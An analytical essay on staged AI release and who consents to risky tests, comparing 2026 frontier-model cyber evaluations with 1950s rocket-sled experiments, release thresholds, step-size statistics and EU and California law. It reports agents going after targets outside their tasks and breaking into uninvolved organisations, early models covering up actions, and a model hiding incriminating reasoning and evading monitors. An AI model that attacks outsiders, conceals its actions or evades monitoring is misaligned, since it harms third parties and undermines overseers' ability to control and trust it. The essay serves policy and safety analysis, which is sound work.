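Anthropic's testing before release was weaker on what the model might do on its own initiative. Its automated assessment rated Mythos 5's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. In UK AISI's later simulation, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. The simulation is weak evidence of how Fable 5 behaves in ordinary use, with its safeguards on. But it shows that Anthropic had missed a large difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 when it released Fable 5.

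Anthropic has kept this division between a public model and a restricted one. In October it set three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the newest restricted version, which only vetted organisations can use, has the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI opened its cyber models to more people sooner. In February, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in which people who proved their identity got fewer refusals when they asked for help with security work. By April the company was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI argues in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it should not decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves".

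| 2026 | Model | Who got the less restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified individuals; a few organisations for more permissive models |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security companies, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | Two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defence and Daybreak Red for more advanced work, including attacks |
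| September | GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow |

According to OpenAI, the May release was a limited preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes the August tiers. Verifying users' identities makes misuse easier to trace and punish, but it does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions while an honest customer is using it.

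OpenAI therefore had to consider both dangers before releasing Astra. On 1 September, it announced that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. It had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted.

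That zero is encouraging, but the test was modelled on an incident OpenAI already understood. Astra still attempted an attack in about a third of runs in UK AISI's simulation, which it usually identified as fake.

### Thresholds for moving on

Developers publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities and set out what they will do when a model reaches them. The three largest developers treat cyberattacks differently.

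| Company | Cyber threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None among the four risks assessed for Mythos Preview | Decided outside the framework |
| OpenAI | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Stronger safeguards during development and before release |
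| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A safety case before general release |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body has to accept it.

The four risks Anthropic assesses are known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that speeds up AI research. The last has an unusually definite threshold, reached when AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Many of the objectively scored tests had become too easy for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic relied more on trends and on the impressions of its own staff.

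Thresholds did not determine how widely a model was released in either of the year's two main cases. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities, but states that its framework did not require this. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level, and OpenAI released it to the public within days of the announcement. The threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards, but the release decision still depended on the company's judgement that they were sufficient. By then, OpenAI was planning to rewrite its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

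None of these thresholds sets a tolerable number of failures or a limit on uses at the next step. The Naval Biodynamics Laboratory increased the acceleration in its sled tests by 1 g at a time, and a developer can calculate a similar increment for each step of a release.

### How large the next step can be

Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate p, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

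(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 test runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a system's failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot establish that.

Now suppose the next step will involve N uses, and the developer can tolerate F failures in it. At the upper bound, the expected number of failures is 3N/n. Setting this to F and rearranging gives the largest permissible step:

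N = F × n/3

If the bookshop agent has processed 10,000 refunds correctly and the developer can afford to reimburse 30 mistakes, the next step can be 100,000 refunds. If those are all correct too, the total is 110,000, and the following step can be 1.1 million.

| Tolerable failures per step | Largest next step after 10,000 clean runs | Clean steps needed to reach a billion runs in total |
|---|---|---|
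| 300 | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| 30 | 100,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 17 |
| 0.01 (about a 1 per cent chance of one failure) | 33 | About 3,460 |

These limits apply to the average outcome. If the true rate is at the upper bound, a developer who expects 30 failures could see nearly 40 by chance. One failure in 10,000 runs also raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so if the developer can tolerate 30 failures, the largest next step falls from 100,000 runs to about 63,000.

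The method suits mistaken refunds because the developer can pay them back, count them and fix the cause. The last row of the table covers failures that are unacceptable even once. With a tolerance of 0.01, each step can increase the total number of runs by only 1/300, so a developer would need more than 200 clean steps to double it. Clean runs alone cannot justify releasing a system if a single failure might be catastrophic. The developer needs another reason to believe that the failure cannot happen, such as a physical barrier or good evidence that the system lacks the ability to cause it.

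The runs may also not be independent. Suppose the 10,000 runs were in 100 groups of 100, and the agents in each group could exchange messages and tended to fail together. The developer has then observed at most 100 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 3 per cent, or 30,000 failures in a million uses. OpenAI's agents behaved much like this in July. Attackers also make runs dependent, because once one finds a way past the safeguards, others can copy it.

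The calculation includes only the failures that someone notices. If monitoring catches half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to. A record with no observed failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for one that reasons openly.

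Finally, the runs have to come from the same system in similar use. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had reached Fable 5.2 by November. A developer that changes its model every few months can carry over some evidence from earlier versions, but cannot simply add the old runs to the new ones.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving car companies also release their cars in steps, and the cars' failures are easier to count. Waymo, which grew out of a Google project, tested its cars on a closed course at a former Air Force base in California, and then on public roads with a person at the wheel who could take over. In October 2020 it opened a driverless ride service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, and it later expanded to other cities.

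The supervised step still put others at risk. In March 2018 an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The pedestrian, like the maintainer whom UK AISI's agents tried to deceive, had not agreed to take part in a test.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. This is good evidence about serious crashes in general, but deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, used the same bound to calculate how far cars must drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Even if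 the Waymo cars had caused no deaths in 56.7 million miles, the bound would have allowed a death rate nearly five times the human one.

Regulators and companies could accept that uncertainty because a car crash harms only the people in and around the car. A company can also limit its fleet to certain streets, speeds and weather, or take the cars off the road. In October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company stopped its driverless cars across the country.

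The cars in a fleet run similar software, so they can share a fault, as AI agents can. An office assistant that can only draft letters is about as easy to limit as a car. An agent with a command line and an internet connection is harder to limit because, unlike a car at an unfamiliar junction, it might respond to an unfamiliar problem by looking for a way into another company's computers.

### What cannot be withdrawn

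A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after release. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, though the withdrawal was disruptive and perhaps unnecessary. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling the model for every customer. Anthropic objected that the apparent reason, a narrow way around the safeguards, did not justify recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people. The government later lifted the order, and Anthropic began to restore access on 1 July, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

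This would not have been possible if Anthropic had published the model's weights, the file of parameters needed to run it. Anyone with suitable computers can copy such a file, remove the model's training to refuse requests, and run it without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in steps, and at each step it could have withheld the next size but could not have recalled the sizes already released.

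Some developers now let people use a model on their servers before publishing the weights, which gives them a short time to change their minds about publishing. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened its Kimi K3 model to users on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run the model, which means far fewer people can use the weights than can download them. This requirement slows the model's spread but doesn't make it reversible, since hardware gets cheaper and people make smaller versions.

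Developers may also lose control of the timing. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers first, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Even if a model's weights stay secret, competitors can copy some of its ability by training their own models on its answers. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 also screen for this copying.

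### The dispute over learning from live use

OpenAI defends gradual release by saying that it learns most from putting systems into the world carefully. Anthropic's experience with its model Mythos Preview is good evidence for this view. Anthropic monitored real use inside the company and found clear cover-ups by early versions of the model in fewer than one in a million transcripts. At a rate of one in a million, a sample of 100,000 transcripts would have had about a 10 per cent chance of containing a cover-up. Testers can provoke rare behaviour, but only if they already know roughly what to look for.

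The case gives less support to those who want to learn about a system through public use. Anthropic's staff discovered the problems on the company's own systems, before any customer had the model. The company learned from live use, and the people who bore most of the risk had chosen to work there. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful abilities "before being fully mitigated".

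People who share this concern want developers to demonstrate safety first, for example with a safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules already require companies to give their reasons for going ahead. But it is hard to say what would count as a demonstration. Test runs cannot show that a failure is impossible, and with each generation it gets harder to argue that a model is too weak to do serious harm. A strict requirement might therefore keep a useful model off the market indefinitely. Its supporters can reply that this is the right result if nobody can explain why the model is safe.

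Delay is also risky. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. If so, software makers who wait for a proof before using such models may face attackers who are already using them. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a much weaker one for releasing the same abilities to everyone, because attackers would also get them sooner.

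A third group holds that developers should not build some systems yet, whatever the release plan. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be developed safely and strong public support for doing so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from the failure of a system able to overpower humanity. Good behaviour by weaker systems would not show that such a system is safe, since the weaker systems never had the opportunity to overpower humanity.

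Supporters of gradual development answer that each generation of models resembles the last closely enough to give useful warning, and that a country or company that stops may be overtaken. The incidents of July 2026 were such a warning, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work because of them. But whether a warning helps depends on whether competitors slow down too. Anthropic thinks the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace itself, as soon as possible. No such mechanism exists, so each company decides for itself how long to wait.

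The step-size calculation supports the third group on one point. If a single failure would be intolerable, no number of successful smaller releases justifies the next one. Gradualists therefore have to show that the failure would be recoverable. They can do this convincingly for an AI shop assistant, but much less convincingly for an agent that can break into most of the world's computers.

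## Who approves a dangerous test and who bears its risk

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to run a test or release a model. The decision to put a person on the first rocket sled was even less formal, because it seems that nobody with the authority to approve it did.

### How a person came to ride the Gee Whiz

The Aero Medical Laboratory had planned to use only dummies, so George Nichols was astonished when Stapp announced that he would ride the sled himself. Nichols called his boss, Jack Northrop. According to Spark, Northrop endorsed human tests because he believed the laboratory supported the change. He also reminded Nichols that the equipment would now have to protect a person.

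The laboratory's leaders promoted Stapp to major even as they told him to stop. They later relented, so he had in effect obtained permission by surviving. If he had died on his first run above 18 g, they would probably have taken his death as proof of the 18 g rule, even if a broken harness had killed him.

Anthropic and its evaluation partner Irregular had a similar misunderstanding in 2026. Anthropic relied on a barrier that was not there, just as Northrop had relied on an approval that the laboratory had not given. When two organisations share a dangerous test, each can assume that the other has taken care of something essential.

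### Written approval at Holloman

Stapp's work at Holloman had formal approval from the start. The test directive of 15 April 1953 set out what he was to study and stated a military need for tolerance up to 55 g, a figure the Air Force later revised. Headquarters of the Air Research and Development Command authorised human runs on 17 March 1954, and Stapp rode two days later. By then headquarters had some evidence from the equipment runs and a run with a chimpanzee.

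In June 1956, Stapp was startled to read in the newspapers that the Air Force had "grounded" him because he was too valuable to risk. The papers attributed this to Brigadier General Marvin Demler, a deputy commander at headquarters. Bushnell writes that the press overplayed Demler's remarks and that Stapp received no official notice. Headquarters disliked the idea of another ride, but Stapp continued to assume that any high-speed run with a person would need its specific approval.

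Spark reports that human tests were suspended after Sonic Wind left the track, but Bushnell's account differs and is more reliable. The difference mattered little in practice because Stapp never rode a rocket sled again. After headquarters counted 62 public appearances by Stapp in about eight months, Demler objected to his attending a professional meeting.

### The exception for physicians

In August 1947, four months before Stapp's first ride, judges at Nuremberg finished trying Nazi doctors for crimes that included deadly experiments on prisoners. Their ruling contained ten rules for experiments on people, now known as the *Nuremberg Code*. According to the website Fourmilab, Stapp studied the Nazi records of such experiments, was appalled, and took steps to preserve them when he learned that the Army meant to destroy them.

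The Nuremberg Code's first rule makes voluntary, informed consent essential. The fifth forbids any experiment if there is prior reason to believe it will cause death or disabling injury, "except, perhaps," when the experimental physicians are also subjects.

Anyone who believed the 18 g rule had a reason to forbid every run above 18 g. Stapp could have replied that crash evidence had already undermined the rule, and that each ride gave him more reason to expect to survive a slightly harder one. Or he could have relied on the exception, since he was a physician and rode first.

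The first reply is much stronger. The judges qualified the exception with "perhaps", and it is hard to see why a doctor's willingness to die would make a deadly experiment worth doing. It is also unclear how the exception applies to the other volunteers who rode the Gee Whiz. It might allow a doctor who has taken a risk to ask others to take it too, but Stapp's going first would not have made the ride safer for someone with a weaker spine.

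### The 1953 rules and the later committees

The US military dropped the exception when it adopted the Code. The Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), a memorandum that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed on 26 February, repeats most of the Code almost word for word. It also requires volunteers to consent in writing before a witness, and requires the Secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force to approve in writing both the experiment and the person in charge of it.

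These rules covered only research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, so they did not apply to the sled tests. Stapp may never have seen them. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) explains that the memorandum containing them had limited distribution because it was Top Secret. The Air Force had forwarded it to six senior offices by 10 March 1953, but the department found no evidence that it went any further.

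The Air Force's 1952 regulation required officers to justify their research and describe its design, but did not mention consent. The Air Force did not require written, informed consent until October 1965, when it also began requiring a research committee to review each study involving people. Studies approved locally on the committee's recommendation then went to the Surgeon General. By 1943, the Secretary of the Navy already had to approve all research on service personnel, and the Navy's 1951 medical manual required that they take part voluntarily.

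A committee can judge a test's risk without being as eager as the researcher to run it. Weiss and Lustick gave the committee at the Naval Biodynamics Laboratory a list of earlier studies so its members could check the proposed limits themselves.

By the late 1970s, Air Force volunteers received a detailed warning before they rode a centrifuge, a machine that produces sustained g-force by swinging its rider in a circle. Whinnery and Gillingham's *Medical Standards for Experimental Human Use in Acceleration Stress Research* lists the hazards staff described, including seizures, fractured vertebrae and abnormal heart rhythms. Over three years, 544 people made 9,831 runs. Of these, 67, or about one in 147, ended in a loss of consciousness without severe convulsions, and two more involved severe convulsions.

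Volunteers also felt able to leave. Of 114 applicants over two years, 32 dropped out or failed the screening after their physical examination. Sixteen of them left by choice, five because of motion sickness, three after losing consciousness, and eight because they lacked the motivation to continue.

The Nuremberg Code lets a subject end an experiment that he feels unable to continue. On the centrifuge, staff aborted a run if the rider reported unusual pain, lost too much of his vision or had a heart rate above 200. A sled rider could not end a run once the rockets had fired, so he could only refuse the next one.

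### The animals

Rules that protect volunteers can increase the burden on animals. The Nuremberg Code calls for human experiments to be based on the results of animal tests, and the American Medical Association's 1946 principles required researchers to study the danger of each experiment in animals first.

Chimpanzees took the worst exposures on the sleds, and several died. They could not consent to a run or refuse the next one, and they had nothing to gain from a better ejection seat. Stapp rode the sled himself, but at Holloman his crew sent chimpanzees ahead of him. Without consent, the only possible defence of these tests is that the benefit to pilots outweighed the harm to the animals.

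### Who decides at an AI company

The main AI companies have written down who approves a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. A board safety committee can delay a release. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether the safeguards were sufficient. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal governance body, and in September 2025 it extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal uses.

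These people all work for the company or sit on its board. They may be careful and well informed, but they have an interest in the release, much as Stapp had an interest in his next ride. A government can sometimes overrule them, as the US government did when it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026.

The authority to stop an evaluation is useful only if someone sees the need for it. When Anthropic found signs on 23 July that Claude might have reached the internet, it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. OpenAI's staff could also have stopped their run after the alert in June, but they saw no need to. Headquarters had a simpler task in 1954, because the danger to a rider on Sonic Wind was obvious.

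### People who had agreed to nothing

None of the organisations that the agents attacked in 2026 had agreed to take part in a test, and two of the three that Anthropic identified at first had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, three days after it found the incidents, and had still not reached the third organisation when it published its report. An organisation that did not know about the attack could not object or replace its stolen passwords.

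In computer security, a company that hires experts to attack its systems normally gives its consent in a signed agreement that specifies which systems they may attack, when, and how. AI developers could use similar agreements to test agents on real systems.

But this would cover only the targets the developer had chosen. Nobody could have asked the owners of the systems that ran Claude's booby-trapped package for consent, because nobody knew in advance who would install it. A developer can get consent from everyone at risk only if it can keep the agent away from people who haven't consented.

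### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that introducing a technology into society amounts to an experiment if people have little experience of using it. Engineers who introduce such a technology may be unable to identify their subjects or describe the likely risks, as medical researchers usually can.

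Requiring everyone's consent would also give each affected person a veto, however large the benefit to others. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who wrote a textbook on engineering ethics, suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that each member would still have a veto if the group had to be unanimous, and doubts that a majority decision would count as informed consent.

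He proposes 16 conditions instead, based on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and ensuring justice. In place of individual consent, he asks that democratically legitimised bodies approve the experiment. A majority could still sacrifice a few people for the benefit of the rest, so he adds that those affected should be informed, have influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. He also asks that hazards and benefits be distributed fairly.

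His framework is meant for technology entering society, after developers have used other reasonable means, such as laboratory tests, to learn about its risks. A sealed evaluation is one of those earlier tests. The evaluations of 2026 became experiments on society when the agents reached real people and companies. Seven of his conditions show the main differences from the sled tests.

| Condition | Sled runs with volunteers | Cyber evaluations in 2026 |
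|---|---|---|
| Contain the risk as far as reasonably possible | Met for outsiders | Failed at OpenAI and Irregular; internet left open at UK AISI |
| Scale up deliberately | Mostly met, with dummies and animals first | Weak: precautions lagged behind the models' abilities |
| Be able and willing to stop | Only between runs | Possible during a run, but staff often did not know they needed to |
| Inform the subjects | Met for Stapp, who designed the tests | Not met for the people and organisations attacked |
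| Get approval from a democratically legitimised body | Military headquarters, from 1954 | Companies approved their own tests; UK AISI is part of a government |
| Let subjects withdraw | Only between runs | Impossible for those who did not know |
| Reverse the harm or compensate for it | Most injuries healed | Owners can change passwords but cannot recall copied data |

The sled runs do better on most of these conditions, mainly because the people at risk were few and known. They do less well if the chimpanzees count as subjects. Van de Poel wants vulnerable subjects to be excluded, given extra protection or given a particular benefit, and none of this was done for the chimpanzees.

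Official approval was not enough to protect outsiders. UK AISI answers to an elected government, yet its agents tried to deceive a software maintainer who knew nothing about the test. The US Air Force also answered to elected leaders, but hardly anyone outside it could have debated the sled programme before it began. A body with a democratic mandate also has to understand the risk and be willing to refuse, and van de Poel's condition guarantees neither.

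### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to treating some AI tests as experiments on people. Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which an authority supervises the development and testing of AI systems before they go on sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 required each member state to have at least one running by 2 August 2026. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can effectively reduce. The developer remains liable for harm to others. Article 58 covers how the sandboxes operate, and Article 59 limits their use of personal data.

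Outside these programmes, Article 60 covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as those for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. The developer must submit a plan to the authority, which can refuse it. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. The developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

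Under Article 61, people must give informed consent before they take part. The developer must explain the test's purpose, how long it will last and any inconvenience it may cause. People can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement when asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

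If a company tested a hiring system on real applicants, these rules would protect them better than the Air Force's 1952 regulation protected its volunteers. But they would have done little for the organisations that the agents attacked in 2026. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, apart from real-world tests, and Anthropic thought it was running a simulation, so it had no subjects to ask. The Act also defines a subject as a person who takes part in the test, which hardly describes a company whose database an agent breaks into by mistake.

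Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not require consent from people a test might affect.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses use inside companies more directly. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively themselves, and how they manage the risk that a model might evade their oversight during internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

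The developer still decides whether to run a test or release a system, because the law does not require the state to approve either. The law also counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so the break-ins of 2026 would not qualify under those. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Lawyers could argue over whether the OpenAI incident fits, since the evaluation was meant to test hacking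 but not deception of OpenAI. Any report would go to the state, so this duty would not ensure that the affected company heard about the incident.

### Whether self-experimentation justified the sled runs

Stapp's rides have moral appeal. He understood the danger better than anyone he could have recruited, and he did not ask volunteers to ride at any combination of settings he had not tried first. Riding the sled himself also gave him a strong reason to make sure the brakes worked.

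Stapp's consent could not make the tests worthwhile. If aircraft designers had already known how much force a pilot could survive, another dangerous ride would have been pointless. Nichols, who helped Stapp into the sled in December 1954, saw "no real justification for being killed from the deceleration". Riding first also gave Stapp influence over others. A junior officer may find it harder to refuse a commander who has just taken the same risk, so self-experimentation can make the next volunteer's consent less free.

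Stapp could consent only for himself, so his consent did not justify any of the harm to the chimpanzees. It also would not have made the test acceptable if the track had pointed at a town, where a sled that ran off the end might have killed people. His consent mattered as much as it did because the desert and the rails left him as the main person in danger. It was therefore only part of the justification, along with the expected benefit to pilots, the gradual increases in force and the protection of outsiders.

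### Whether AI developers could take a similar risk

The nearest equivalent would be for a company to expose its own systems first, for example by letting an agent work with its payroll, code or executives' accounts before offering it to customers. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Mythos Preview to its staff, and the failures that followed mostly affected their own work. This is fairer than starting with strangers, and it gives the people who approve the step a personal reason to be careful.

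A developer might try to share the risk of a test by deliberately leaving its own systems within an agent's reach, but that risk is less well contained than the risk of a sled ride. A company's systems hold other people's data and connect to other companies, so the test might give the agent a route to outsiders and increase the risk to them.

A company can also accept financial risk by promising to compensate anyone its tests harm, and by buying insurance or setting money aside to pay them. The fines under California's law are a weak substitute, because the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Compensation could cover rebuilding a server, but it may do little for someone whose private records are already public.

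Stapp's exposure also produced the measurements that designers needed, because his body was similar to a pilot's. An executive who risked her own bank account would learn something about how an agent treats bank accounts, but very little about what it might do to a hospital. At the extreme, an AI catastrophe that killed most people would probably kill the system's developers too. That gives them a strong reason to avoid it, but it does not mean that anyone else has agreed to the risk.
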